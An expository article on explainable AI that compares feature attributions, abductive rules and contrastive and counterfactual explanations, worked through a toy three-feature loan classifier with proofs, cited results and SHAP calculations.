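# Several explanations of one prediction: when they complement, reinforce or contradict each other

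## The kinds of explanation and what each one claims

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develop methods for explaining why a machine-learning model gave a particular output, such as refusing a loan or marking a patient as high-risk. Some methods use scores to rank parts of the input by influence. Others give rules that guarantee the output, changes that would reverse it, or accounts of what caused it. These methods often give different answers for the same model and the same case. Sometimes at least one answer is wrong, but often each correctly answers a different question. Telling these situations apart requires knowing exactly what each kind of explanation claims.

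A model here is a function f that takes an input, a list of values for features such as income or age, and returns an output. The output for a particular input is called the model's prediction, even if it isn't about the future. A local explanation explains a single prediction, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of house prices, where location may matter most overall while size matters more for one specific home. People who want to know about their own case want a local explanation.

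A very small model makes the differences between local explanations easy to check. Suppose a lender records three yes-or-no features of each applicant: x1 is 1 if the applicant has a steady income, x2 is 1 if the applicant has no unpaid debts, and x3 is 1 if somebody has agreed to guarantee the loan. The lender's classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) returns 1, approval, if (x1 and x2) or x3, and otherwise 0, refusal. Of the eight possible inputs, it refuses three, (0,0,0), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), and approves the other five. We want to explain the approval of an applicant who has all three features in her favour, so the input is (1,1,1) and the output is 1.

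### What moved the output, and what guarantees it

The best-known kind of explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its influence on one prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the underlying question as which features mattered and by how much.

One way to get such numbers is to approximate the complicated model near the input with a simple one. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which does this. LIME makes altered copies of the input and records the model's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum of the features to these outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. Each feature's weight in the sum is its score.

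Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods share one form:

g(z) = φ0 + φ1z1 + … + φMzM

Here zi is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and φi is the feature's score. Lundberg and Lee's own method, SHAP, takes φ0 to be the model's average output, the prediction one would make without knowing any of a case's features. It then divides the difference between that average and the actual prediction among the features. They proved that only one set of scores of this form has all three of these properties: the scores add up to the prediction, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature's contribution stays the same or grows.

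The uniqueness proof depends on a prior decision about what it means for a feature to be absent, so it doesn't establish that the method is the right one. One can replace the feature with a fixed value, average over values from the whole population, or average only over cases that share the features still present. These choices lead to different scores, so a score is always relative to some comparison. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

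Scores also don't show which features are enough to guarantee a prediction. A user who learns that x3 has the highest score still doesn't know whether x3 alone is enough for approval. An abductive explanation gives a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are, with no feature that could be left out. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines a set X of features as an abductive explanation of f(v) if every input that agrees with v on X gets the output f(v), and no proper subset of X has this property. The explanation can be read as a rule of the form "if these values, then this output".

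A set is "smallest" here if removing any feature would leave it insufficient for the prediction, even if another sufficient set has fewer features. For the applicant (1,1,1), x3 = 1 is enough for approval by itself, so {3} is an abductive explanation. {1,2} is also one, because a steady income and no unpaid debts are enough together but neither is enough alone.

A feature is relevant to a prediction if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation of that prediction. All three features are relevant at (1,1,1), but a feature that is relevant to one prediction can be irrelevant to another. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses the same function, without the lending story, and explains its output at (1,0,0), which in our example is a refusal. The only abductive explanation there is {2,3}, meaning that unpaid debts and no guarantor ensure a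 refusal whatever the income. Income (x1) is therefore irrelevant to this refusal, although the classifier uses it elsewhere.

The guarantee makes abductive explanations long. Ignatiev and his co-authors computed them for 3,755 predictions on 21 datasets with between 7 and 60 features. The median rule had 8 features for models built from many decision trees and 15 for neural networks, even though the networks were tiny, with at most about a thousand adjustable numbers. Few people would find a 15-part condition illuminating, even though it is exact.

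### What would reverse the output, and what brought it about

Someone refused a loan will probably ask what could have changed the decision, rather than what guaranteed it. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) separates "Why did I get the loan?" from "Why didn't I get the loan?" and pairs the second question with contrastive explanations. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed so that the prediction changes. Formally, a set Y is a contrastive explanation of f(v) if at least one input that differs from v only on features in Y gets a different output, and no proper subset of Y has this property. The abductive definition concerns every input rather than at least one, and a theorem in the same paper shows that this small logical difference closely links the two kinds of explanation.

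A counterfactual explanation goes further than a contrastive one by giving an altered input, close to the original, that receives a different prediction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, applied the idea to automated decisions about people and discussed three uses for it: understanding a decision, contesting it, and altering future ones. When a feature is yes-or-no, naming it as the one to change practically gives its new value, but a numerical feature can change to many values. If the contrastive explanation of a refusal is {income}, then some other income would have led to approval, but the applicant doesn't know which.

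A concrete altered input shows only that one case would come out differently. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva therefore propose a stronger sort of counterfactual, which specifies both the change and what must stay fixed to guarantee the new output. For example, if the refused applicant (1,0,0) pays off the debts and keeps the steady income, the output is 1 with or without a guarantor. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish five types of counterfactual explanation, some local and some global, so the word "counterfactual" alone doesn't specify what an explanation claims.

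Causal explanations describe what would happen under an intervention that set some quantity to a new value. The intervention can be on the model's intermediate computations between input and output, or on the world that produces the inputs. *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (2013), an older work on explanation in general, distinguishes the world from a judgement about it by separating what someone would accept as an explanation of a condition from what they would accept as an explanation of a doctor's belief in it. For example, a rash may fully explain why the doctor believes a patient has measles, but it doesn't explain why the patient has measles.

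The lender's applicant shows why this matters. If we change x1 to 0 in her file and leave the rest alone, the classifier still approves her. But suppose she actually loses her job, and her guarantor withdraws on hearing of it. The input is then (0,1,0), and the classifier refuses her. We could not have predicted this refusal from the formula (x1 and x2) or x3 alone, because it contains no information on how guarantors behave. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading attributions as causal effects in the world for the same reason. Most methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and these become causal only under assumptions about how the data arise, which users rarely state.

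### One applicant, several true answers

A small table can show the answers for the applicant (1,1,1) to every question except the causal one, which needs facts about the world. The SHAP scores assume that the eight possible inputs are equally likely, which makes the features independent.

| Kind of explanation | Result for (1,1,1) | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive explanations | {3} and {1,2} | x3 = 1 guarantees approval; so do x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 together |
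| Contrastive explanations | {1,3} and {2,3} | Changing x1 and x3, or x2 and x3, leads to refusal |
| Counterfactual explanations | (0,1,0) and (1,0,0) | These are the closest inputs that the classifier refuses |
| SHAP scores | x1: 1/12, x2: 1/12, x3: 5/24 | These are the features' shares in the rise from the average output, 5/8, to 1 |

To someone new to the field, these explanations could seem to contradict each other. The scores rank x3 first, at two and a half times the score of either other feature. Yet one of the two rules guarantees approval without using x3, and changing x3 alone doesn't change the outcome, since (1,1,0) is approved just as (1,1,1) is.

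All three statements are true, and each is about something different. The list of three refused inputs is enough to confirm the last two. The rule {1,2} guarantees approval because no refused input has both x1 and x2 at 1. Changing x3 alone does not lead to refusal because (1,1,0) is not on the list. The scores average over many partial states of knowledge about the applicant, and in several of those states, learning that she has a guarantor raises the expected output by a lot (the arithmetic is in the comparison of scores and rules).

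### Contradiction, difference, reinforcement and complementarity

Two explanations contradict each other if they cannot both be true of the same model and the same input. For example, the claim that a steady income (x1 = 1) guarantees approval contradicts the claim that changing only x2 and x3 can lead to refusal, because a guarantee would hold whatever the values of x2 and x3. The first claim is false, since the classifier refuses (1,0,0). These claims come from different kinds of explanation, but contradictions can also arise between explanations of the same kind.

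The words "same model" matter in that definition. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) describes a defendant whom two models both assess as high-risk. For XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, the main factor is prior convictions, at 38%. For logistic regression, which combines features in a weighted sum, it is age, at 42%. Both explanations can be right because they describe different models, just as two judges can reach the same verdict for different reasons.

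Two explanations merely differ if they name different features, or weigh them differently, but can both be true. The rules {3} and {1,2} differ in this sense, and so can two sets of scores from a single method. If SHAP compares the applicant with someone who has all three features at 0, instead of with the average over all inputs, the scores become 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. The score of x3 more than triples, from 5/24 to 2/3, although the model and the applicant are the same. Each set of scores is correct for its own comparison. If two programs returned these different scores for x3 using the *same* comparison, the scores would contradict each other, and at least one of the programs would have a bug.

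The number of rules a feature appears in and the feature's attribution both look like measures of importance. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, warns that they mean different things: a rule count reflects how much the model depends on a feature to separate the classes, whereas an attribution reflects how far the feature pushes the prediction towards or away from a class. For the applicant (1,1,1), each feature occurs in exactly one abductive explanation. Counting therefore ranks the three features equally, which does not contradict SHAP, even though SHAP ranks one feature clearly highest.

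Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, use "contradictory" more broadly, for any explanations that convey conflicting information, including cases where LIME and SHAP differ although both are faithful to the model. This usage reflects a real problem, since users who see two different rankings do ask why they differ, and may stop trusting the system or pick whichever method is more popular. But it is less useful for deciding whether an explanation is wrong, because explanations that are contradictory in this sense can both be true of the same model and input. Bove and colleagues themselves say that LIME and SHAP should be expected to differ because they rest on different assumptions.

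One explanation reinforces another if learning it makes the other more likely to be right. For example, suppose an auditor can submit applications to the lender's classifier but cannot see the formula, and she suspects that a guarantor is always enough. A search for reversals then returns (0,1,0), in which x3 has changed. If her suspicion were false, some reversal would leave x3 at 1, and the search might have found that one, so the result should raise her confidence somewhat. How much depends on the search, because a program that changes x3 in every trial would have produced the same kind of reversal whether or not she was right.

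Two explanations are complementary if each contains information that the other lacks. Xuan and colleagues build a method around this idea, and their main example is a model of heart-attack risk. The attribution ranks cholesterol first, so a patient may wrongly infer that lowering cholesterol alone is enough. The counterfactual suggests slightly lower blood pressure and a little more exercise, so the patient may wrongly infer that cholesterol hardly matters. Xuan and colleagues expect that showing both explanations together would prevent both mistakes, but they leave user studies to future work.

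They also want the two explanations to overlap a little, so that people can fit them together, but not so much that one repeats the other. By that standard, they consider decision rules and counterfactuals largely redundant as a pair. This seems too strong for the lender's classifier. Someone who has only the rule {3} knows nothing about income or debts. The counterfactual (0,1,0) shows them that income matters once the guarantor is gone, which is new and useful. The complete list of rules does determine the complete list of contrastive explanations, and vice versa, but people rarely get complete lists.

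These relations can overlap. For example, the rules {3} and {1,2} are both different and complementary. We have to give up an explanation only when two of them contradict each other.

### Faithful, correct and convincing

An explanation's faithfulness is how correctly it describes what the model does. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define it for a single input as the extent to which the explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour on that input. They argue that faithfulness often can't be measured yet, because an explanation has to make a definite claim before its accuracy can be judged, and some common explanations don't. A list of scores could be a forecast of how the output changes when each feature changes, just a ranking of the features, or a way of picking out the top few. A bare set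 of important features is also ambiguous, because it may mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to support it.

Take the explanation "x3" for the approval of applicant (1,1,1), and let deleting a feature mean setting it to 0. One standard test, called sufficiency, deletes everything except the named features, and a smaller fall in the output is better. Keeping only x3 gives (0,0,1), which is still approved, so the explanation gets a perfect score. Another standard test, comprehensiveness, deletes the named features, and a larger fall is better. Deleting x3 gives (1,1,0), which is also approved, so the explanation gets the worst possible score for an approved applicant. "x3" is therefore faithful as a claim about what is enough for approval, but not as a claim about what the approval depends on. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such tests can rank the same two explanations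 in opposite orders, and they argue that the choice of test should depend on what people will use the explanation for.

Abductive and contrastive explanations don't have this problem, because the claim is part of the definition. They are true or false as they stand. (Whether they answer the question that the user had in mind is another matter.)

Credit law in the United States only partly specifies what an explanation must claim. A creditor who refuses a loan must give the applicant the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rule requires faithfulness, since the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". But the same interpretation doesn't require creditors to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it prescribes no single method for choosing the reasons. One method it offers as an example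 is to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people at or just above the passing score. Another uses the average of all applicants instead, which could yield different reasons for the same refusal. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the notices are meant both to discourage discrimination and to help applicants improve. The actual grounds of the decision matter for the first purpose, while the second depends on what applicants could change.

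Faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the prediction was correct. Suppose the applicant gets her loan and never repays it. The approval was a mistake, but "a guarantor was enough" is still a faithful explanation of it. The explanation is arguably more valuable now, because the lender can use it to find which part of the classifier to reconsider. An unfaithful explanation would lead the lender to the wrong part. Bove and colleagues say that a successful explanation requires an accurate prediction, a faithful explanation that meets the user's needs, and a user who understands it properly. They call an explanation misleading if either the prediction or the explanation method is at fault, but the two faults are worth distinguishing because a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction contains nothing false.

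Whether an explanation increases trust is a separate question from whether it is faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues presented LIME as a help in deciding whether to trust a prediction, and one of the uses they tested was finding out why a classifier *shouldn't* be trusted. A faithful explanation may therefore be useful even if it lowers someone's trust. An explanation can also be convincing and tell people very little that is true. "The bank approved the loan because the applicant has a steady income" sounds like something a sensible lender would say. If it means that a steady income guarantees approval, it is false, because the classifier refuses (1,0,0). If it means that losing the steady income would reverse the approval, it is also false, because the classifier approves (0,1,1). It is true only in the sense that a steady income has a positive score of 1/12, and few applicants would take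 it to mean that.

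## How rules and counterfactuals determine each other

The approved applicant (1,1,1) has two abductive explanations, {3} and {1,2}, and two contrastive explanations, {1,3} and {2,3}. Each abductive explanation shares a feature with each contrastive one. The explanation {3} shares x3 with both, while {1,2} shares x1 with {1,3} and x2 with {2,3}. An abductive and a contrastive explanation of the same prediction must always share a feature. Otherwise, we could change the output by changing only the features in the contrastive explanation, which is impossible because the features in the abductive explanation would stay fixed and guarantee the original output.

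In 2020 Ignatiev and colleagues proved a much tighter connection. One set of features "hits" another if the two share at least one feature. Their duality theorem states that the abductive explanations of a prediction are exactly the minimal sets that hit every contrastive explanation, and the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that hit every abductive one. Anyone who has a complete list of one kind can therefore work out the other without querying the model again.

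### Why the theorem holds

Their proof is very short because it uses a theorem on diagnosing faulty systems that Reiter published in 1987. A direct proof isn't much longer. We can call a set of features sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, and reversing if changing only features in the set can change the prediction. An abductive explanation is then a minimal sufficient set, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal reversing set, where minimal means that the set would lose this property if any feature were removed.

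1. Fixing the features in X and letting the others vary is the same as allowing changes only outside X. So X is sufficient exactly when the features outside X do not form a reversing set.
2. A reversing set stays reversing when we add features to it, because the old change is still available. So if some reversing set lies wholly outside X, all the features outside X together form a reversing set, and X is not sufficient.
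3. It follows that X is sufficient exactly when it hits every reversing set.
4. Every reversing set contains a contrastive explanation, which we can find by dropping features until no more can go. So a set that hits every contrastive explanation also hits every reversing set.
5. The sufficient sets are therefore the sets that hit every contrastive explanation, and the minimal ones among them are the abductive explanations.

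The other half of the theorem follows by swapping the roles of "sufficient" and "reversing" throughout.

The applicant (1,1,1) has the contrastive explanations {1,3} and {2,3}. The set {3} hits both. A set without x3 must take x1 from the first and x2 from the second, which gives {1,2}, so {3} and {1,2} are the only minimal hitting sets. Conversely, a set that hits both {3} and {1,2} must contain x3 and either x1 or x2, so the minimal ones are {1,3} and {2,3}.

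One consequence is that the same features occur in both lists. If we remove a feature from an abductive explanation, the remaining features are no longer sufficient. They therefore share no feature with some contrastive explanation, and the removed feature must belong to that contrastive explanation. So we could have defined relevant features through contrastive explanations instead.

The complete lists can be long. Ignatiev and colleagues computed both lists for every case in six datasets, using models built from many decision trees. On a lending dataset, a prediction had on average 1.8 abductive and 2.0 contrastive explanations. On the German credit dataset, the averages were 59.2 and 66.8, and finding all the explanations took about 17 seconds per prediction. Fifty-nine rules about one loan are too many for most people to read, but a program can use them.

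### Growing a rule out of counterfactuals

Looking for a counterfactual is usually much easier than checking a rule. Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, give the example of a Yelp review dataset with 34 features, where a typical explanation involves about 10. If each feature has N possible values, trying every change to 10 given features takes N^10 queries to the model, and the search can stop as soon as it finds a counterfactual. Checking a rule that fixes those 10 features takes N^24 queries, because the model has to give the same output for every combination of the other 24.

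They use the duality to make the easier search do the harder job. Their method needs the case to be explained, a classifier that it can query, and a counterfactual search program that accepts constraints on the inputs it returns. It then builds a rule as follows:

1. Take a candidate rule, which can be empty at first.
2. Search for counterfactuals that still satisfy the candidate. If there are none, stop, because the candidate has no exceptions.
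3. For each counterfactual found, list the conditions true of the original case that the counterfactual violates.
4. Add to the candidate a minimal set of conditions that includes at least one from each list, and go back to step 2. If there are several such sets, each gives a new candidate.

The conditions here are bounds set by the case's own values, such as "income at most 500". In an example from Geng and colleagues, a refused customer is 50 years old and has 4 open accounts, an income of 500 and a debt of 10,000. The current candidate rule is "at most 50 years old and at least 4 accounts". The search returns two approved variants of the customer that satisfy it, one with 5 accounts and an income of 900, and one with an income of 600 and a debt of 2,000. The first violates "at most 4 accounts" and "income at most 500". The second violates "income at most 500" and "debt at least 10,000".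 Adding "income at most 500" to the rule excludes both variants, and so does adding both "at most 4 accounts" and "debt at least 10,000". If neither of the resulting rules has exceptions, the method selects the one with the income condition because it has fewer conditions.

The loop can add unnecessary conditions to a rule. Suppose the first search on the lender's classifier, for the applicant (1,1,1), returns (0,1,0), which changes x1 and x3. The new candidates are {1} and {3}. With x3 fixed at 1 the search finds nothing, so {3} is finished. With x1 fixed at 1 it finds (1,0,0), so {1} grows into either {1,2} or {1,3}. The rule {1,3} guarantees approval, but so does {3} alone, so x1 is unnecessary. One of the paper's two main algorithms, which mixes and mutates a population of candidates, therefore has an optional last stage that tries to delete each condition in turn. The other always extends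 the shortest candidate first, so it would have stopped at {3}.

Geng and colleagues tested both algorithms on 1,000 artificial classifiers, each defined by a single rule with 2, 4, 6 or 8 conditions. Both recovered the exact rule every time. The researchers also found no exceptions to the rules generated for decision trees on real data. With neural networks on two datasets, 9% and 16% of the rules from the population-based algorithm had exceptions, as did 1% and 23% of those from the greedy one. The counterfactual search had missed these exceptions, and the loop stops whenever the search finds none, even if some exist. Since the same search program also checked the finished rules, the true failure rates on real data may be higher. The result for artificial classifiers is more reliable because the correct rules were known in advance.

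### Counterfactuals that hold over a region

The refused applicant (1,0,0) would be approved if she paid off her debts, but not if she also lost her job. A contrastive explanation leaves out such conditions because it shows only that some change works if everything else stays the same.

Amgoud and Cooper distinguish two strengths of counterfactual in their axioms. Weak validity requires that putting the new values into the original input changes the prediction. Strong validity requires that every input with the new values gets a different prediction from the original. "No unpaid debts" is weakly valid for (1,0,0), while "a guarantor" is strongly valid. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always return an answer that is strongly valid and consists only of changed values. One counterexample is a classifier that returns 1 when exactly one of two features is 1, and so returns 0 for (0,0).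 Changing either feature changes the prediction only if the other stays at 0, and changing both leaves the prediction at 0.

The stronger sort of counterfactual, which also specifies what must stay fixed, avoids this problem. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva call it a conjunctive counterfactual and give it three parts: a set of features to change, an altered input that supplies their new values (the witness), and a set of features that must keep their original values (the support). Every input with the new values on the first set and the original values on the support must get a different prediction from the original, whatever values the remaining features take. For (1,0,0), paying off the debts has the support {1}, whereas finding a guarantor needs no support.

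Even with the guarantee, the minimal sets of features to change are exactly the contrastive explanations, because one can always put every unchanged feature into the support. The guarantee then covers only the witness, which makes it useless. Its value therefore depends on how small the support can be. One can use a rule to find a support, by taking an abductive explanation of the *witness* and removing the changed features from it.

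This works because any rule for the witness must contain all the changed features. If a rule left one out, we could set every feature outside the rule back to its original value, and the rule would still guarantee the new prediction. That would be a reversal with fewer changes, so the original set of changes wouldn't be minimal. This result connects a reversal at one input to a rule at a neighbouring input with the opposite outcome, whereas the duality theorem connects rules and reversals for the same input.

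The experiments used the 3,755 predictions on which the same paper measured rule length. For both kinds of model, the programs found a conjunctive counterfactual for every prediction.

| | Tree ensembles | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Features changed (median) | 1 | 1 |
| Features held fixed (median) | 7 | 17 |
| Features left free (mean) | 58.3% | 17.4% |
| Guarantee covers only the witness | 0.2% of cases | 21.8% of cases |
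| Time per prediction (mean) | 2.1 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

The guarantee is a real improvement over a single altered input for tree ensembles, but it is much weaker for neural networks, where it is empty in about a fifth of cases. Choosing a witness further from the boundary between classes raised the share of free features to 22.2% and cut the empty cases to 11.8%. The paper has no results for networks as large as those now used for language or images.

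Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva also compared their method with two alternatives. One follows a standard philosophical account on which a counterfactual must hold in all the closest possible worlds, so a program must list every closest input with a different prediction. For tree ensembles, 428 of the 3,755 searches did not finish within five minutes, and one that did listed 17,697 inputs. The other alternative takes a counterfactual from an ordinary program and then computes a rule for it. With DiCE, a popular program of this kind, the rule left out at least one changed feature in 22.6% of cases for tree ensembles and 9.2% for neural networks. By the argument above, DiCE had recommended an unnecessary change in those cases.

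### Two sufficient reasons for one approval

The rules {3} and {1,2} share no feature, and each is sufficient for approval. Philosophers call an event overdetermined when it has two separate sufficient causes, such as a fire started by two matches when either would have been enough. The approval is overdetermined in a similar, logical sense. A contrastive explanation must include at least one feature from each rule, so it needs at least two features, and changing only one feature cannot reverse the approval.

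The converse doesn't hold. Suppose a classifier approves anyone with at least two of the three features. The rules for (1,1,1) are then {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}. Changing a single feature doesn't reverse this approval either, but any two of the rules share a feature.

Overdetermination is a problem for a principle that the philosopher Jaegwon Kim called explanatory exclusion. McIntyre quotes Kim's 1989 definition, that "no event can be given more than one complete and independent explanation". Kim was writing about the mind, where people often accept both a full physical explanation of an action and a separate full explanation in terms of beliefs and desires. According to *Kim on Causal Exclusion 2*, his main motivation for the causal version was that two complete and independent causes would overdetermine the effect.

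Both of the applicant's rules are complete if "complete" means enough to guarantee the outcome. They are also independent if "independent" means that either could hold without the other, since (1,1,0) satisfies only {1,2} and (0,0,1) satisfies only {3}. Under these definitions, the principle is false of the lender's classifier. An approval can naturally have two sufficient conditions when the formula contains an "or", though it may be odd to think that every human action has two full causes.

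McIntyre notes that Kim immediately recognised that both qualifiers are ambiguous. Someone who wants to keep the principle could therefore read "complete" more strictly, so that a complete explanation might have to include the whole formula and all three of the applicant's values. There would then be only one complete explanation, but the principle would give no reason to reject either rule, because neither was meant to be complete in that sense.

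A more promising defence restricts the principle to causes. In *Causas Excludentes*, Fuhrmann and Mendonça derive it from causal exclusion and the assumption that explanatory claims are factual. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* quotes Kim's statement of causal exclusion, that no single event can have more than one sufficient cause at a given time. Kim exempted genuine overdetermination. Suppose that the lender's program checks for a guarantor first and stops if it finds one. In this run, the guarantor produced the approval and the program never checked income or debts, so {1,2} did not produce it. But {1,2} is still true as a rule, because the same program would have approved her without the guarantor. An abductive explanation states what guarantees the output, so causal exclusion doesn't apply to it.

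Pluralists accept that one fact can have several correct explanations. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, ask why a car is red and list five answers, including the wavelengths it reflects, the fact that someone painted it, and its owner's taste. All five can be reasons, and which of them explains the colour depends on who is asking and what they want to do with the answer. The applicant's rules fit this view. The rule {1,2} is useful if her guarantor wants to withdraw, because it shows that she would still be approved, whereas she needs {3} if she is thinking of leaving her job.

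Even under pluralism, some explanations can be incompatible. In *Explanatory Exclusion and Causal Exclusion*, Gibb argues that Kim's principle rests on an implausible view of what makes explanations distinct, and that a far weaker principle can replace it. For exact rules, ruling out contradictions is enough.

### Where rules start to contradict each other

Two exact rules for different outcomes cannot both fit the same input, because the classifier would have to return two outputs for it. The rules must therefore require different values for at least one feature. The lender's approval rules are "x3 = 1" and "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1". Its refusal rules are "x1 = 0 and x3 = 0" and "x2 = 0 and x3 = 0". Each approval rule differs from each refusal rule in the value it requires for some feature.

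This protection disappears when a program checks rules against only some of the possible inputs. Suppose an auditor has only two old files, an approval of (1,1,1) and a refusal of (0,0,0). Neither file contradicts the rules "a steady income guarantees approval" and "unpaid debts guarantee refusal". But an applicant with a steady income and unpaid debts fits both rules, so at least one must be false. Both are false, because the classifier refuses (1,0,0) and approves (1,0,1).

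*Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) turns the missing property into an axiom called coherence, which requires that explanations for two inputs from different classes never be compatible. In its example, a dataset of 101 zoo animals, every animal that gives milk is a mammal, so "gives milk" is a minimal rule for calling an antelope a mammal. Every animal with feathers in the dataset is a bird, so "has feathers" is a minimal rule for calling a crow a bird. No animal in the data has both features, but the two rules don't exclude an animal that does.

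They prove that a method working from a sample cannot always have all four of these properties:

- It gives at least one explanation for every input.
- Each explanation uses only values that the input actually has.
- No explanation contains a condition that the sample doesn't require.
- The explanations are coherent.

A method can happen to produce coherent rules for particular data. With the auditor's two files, for example, it could use income both times, giving "steady income, so approval" and "no steady income, so refusal". But the theorem means that no method can produce coherent rules for every dataset and classifier.

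Amgoud and colleagues therefore look at what we could give up. One option is to check rules against all possible inputs instead of a dataset. This restores coherence, but checking a rule becomes computationally intractable in general, whereas checking it against a dataset takes time proportional to the size of the data. A second option is to keep only rules that don't conflict with any other rule the data support. For the antelope, this produced an explanation with 14 of the 16 features, which is close to describing the antelope. A third option is to build a simple decision tree that agrees with the classifier on all the data, and to compute exact rules for the tree. These rules are coherent, but they describe the tree, which may differ from the classifier on inputs outside the data.

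Rules can be coherent and still false. The auditor's two income rules never conflict, yet both are false, because the classifier refuses (1,0,0) and approves (0,1,1). A conflict between rules is more informative than the lack of one. It proves that at least one rule is false, and querying the classifier on any input that fits both rules will identify a false one.

Anchors, a method from Ribeiro and co-authors, also produces rules that can clash. It adds conditions to a rule and tests each version on randomly sampled inputs that fit it, so it aims for rules that hold with high probability. On a dataset of US census incomes, Geng and colleagues found exceptions to about 87% of its rules and to 97.4% of the rules from MinSetCover, which checks only the records in a database. These figures overstate the problem, because a rule fails if it has a single exception among all combinations of values,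 including combinations that no real person has. An Anchors rule with rare exceptions can still be a good guide to what the model usually does, but it isn't a guarantee, and we shouldn't apply the duality theorem to it.

### When the duality gives no help

The theorem holds only if both lists are complete, and counterfactual programs rarely return complete lists. If we know only the contrastive explanation {1,3} for the applicant (1,1,1), the minimal sets that hit it are {1} and {3}, but only {3} is a correct rule. A minimal set that hits an incomplete list is either an abductive explanation or too weak to guarantee the prediction, so Geng and colleagues can repair a bad candidate by adding conditions. Some conclusions are safe even with an incomplete list. For example, Ignatiev and colleagues point out that if a contrastive explanation has only one feature, that feature occurs in every abductive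 explanation.

They also note that the theorem applies only when we ask why the model gave this output rather than *any* other. Suppose a lender can approve an application, refuse it or send it to a human. If we collect only the changes that lead from approval to refusal, the sets that hit all of them guarantee only that the model will not refuse the application. It could still send the application to a human instead of approving it.

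Rules and counterfactuals can also seem to violate the theorem when they are computed over different sets of possible inputs. The proof works for any set of inputs, provided both sides use the same one. Suppose the lender's form automatically records unpaid debts for anybody without a steady income, so that x2 can be 1 only if x1 is 1. Among the six inputs that can now occur, "no unpaid debts" is enough for approval, so {2} becomes an abductive explanation of (1,1,1). A counterfactual program that ignores this constraint may still return (0,1,0), which the classifier refuses. The rule {2} and the reversal {1,3} then have no feature in common. If we also limit the counterfactual search to inputs that can occur, the only contrastive explanation is {2,3}, and the minimal sets that hit it are {2} and {3}, which are the rules.

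Constraints on what may change are riskier, because they often apply only to the counterfactuals. Many programs don't change a person's gender or lower their age, which is sensible if the aim is to give advice. But suppose we forbid changes to x3, because the applicant can't control her guarantor, and use the results to build a rule for (1,1,1). The search finds no refusal, since every input with x3 = 1 leads to approval. The loop then stops at once with an empty rule, which implies that the lender approves everybody. Similarly, a rule built from counterfactuals that never change gender could leave out gender even if the model relies on it.

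## Why feature scores and rules can name different features

The abductive and contrastive explanations of a prediction always involve the same features, because the list of one kind determines the list of the other. Feature scores need not match either list. SHAP can give a high score to a feature that occurs in no rule for the prediction, and a score of zero to a feature that guarantees the prediction by itself. Judging whether this is a fault requires knowing how SHAP calculates its scores.

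### How SHAP calculates a score

SHAP borrows from the theory of cooperative games, in which a team earns some amount and the players have to divide it. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide it. His formula needs a function v that gives the worth of every possible team S, and player i then receives

φi = Σ w(S) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], where w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

The sum runs over all teams S that don't include player i, |S| is the number of players in S, and n is the total number of players. The bracket is the value i adds by joining S. The weight w(S) is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. A player's Shapley value is therefore their average contribution over every order in which the team could assemble.

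For SHAP, the players are the features, and a feature joins the team when we learn its value. The worth of a set of features is the output we should expect if we know only those features:

v(S) = E[f(x) | x agrees with the case on S]

Létoffé and colleagues stress that Shapley's formula accepts any function v, and that different functions give different scores. They object to SHAP's use of the expected output as v, not to the formula.

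The lender's classifier approves five of the eight equally likely inputs, so the expected output is 5/8 before we know any features of the approved applicant (1,1,1). If we learn only that x1 = 1, the classifier approves three of the four remaining inputs, so the expected output rises to 3/4. The same holds for x2. If we learn only that x3 = 1, or learn any two features, the expected output is 1. From these numbers we can calculate each feature's contribution in all six orders in which the features can be learned.

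| Order in which we learn the features | x1 adds | x2 adds | x3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 |
| **Average (the SHAP score)** | **1/12** | **1/12** | **5/24** |

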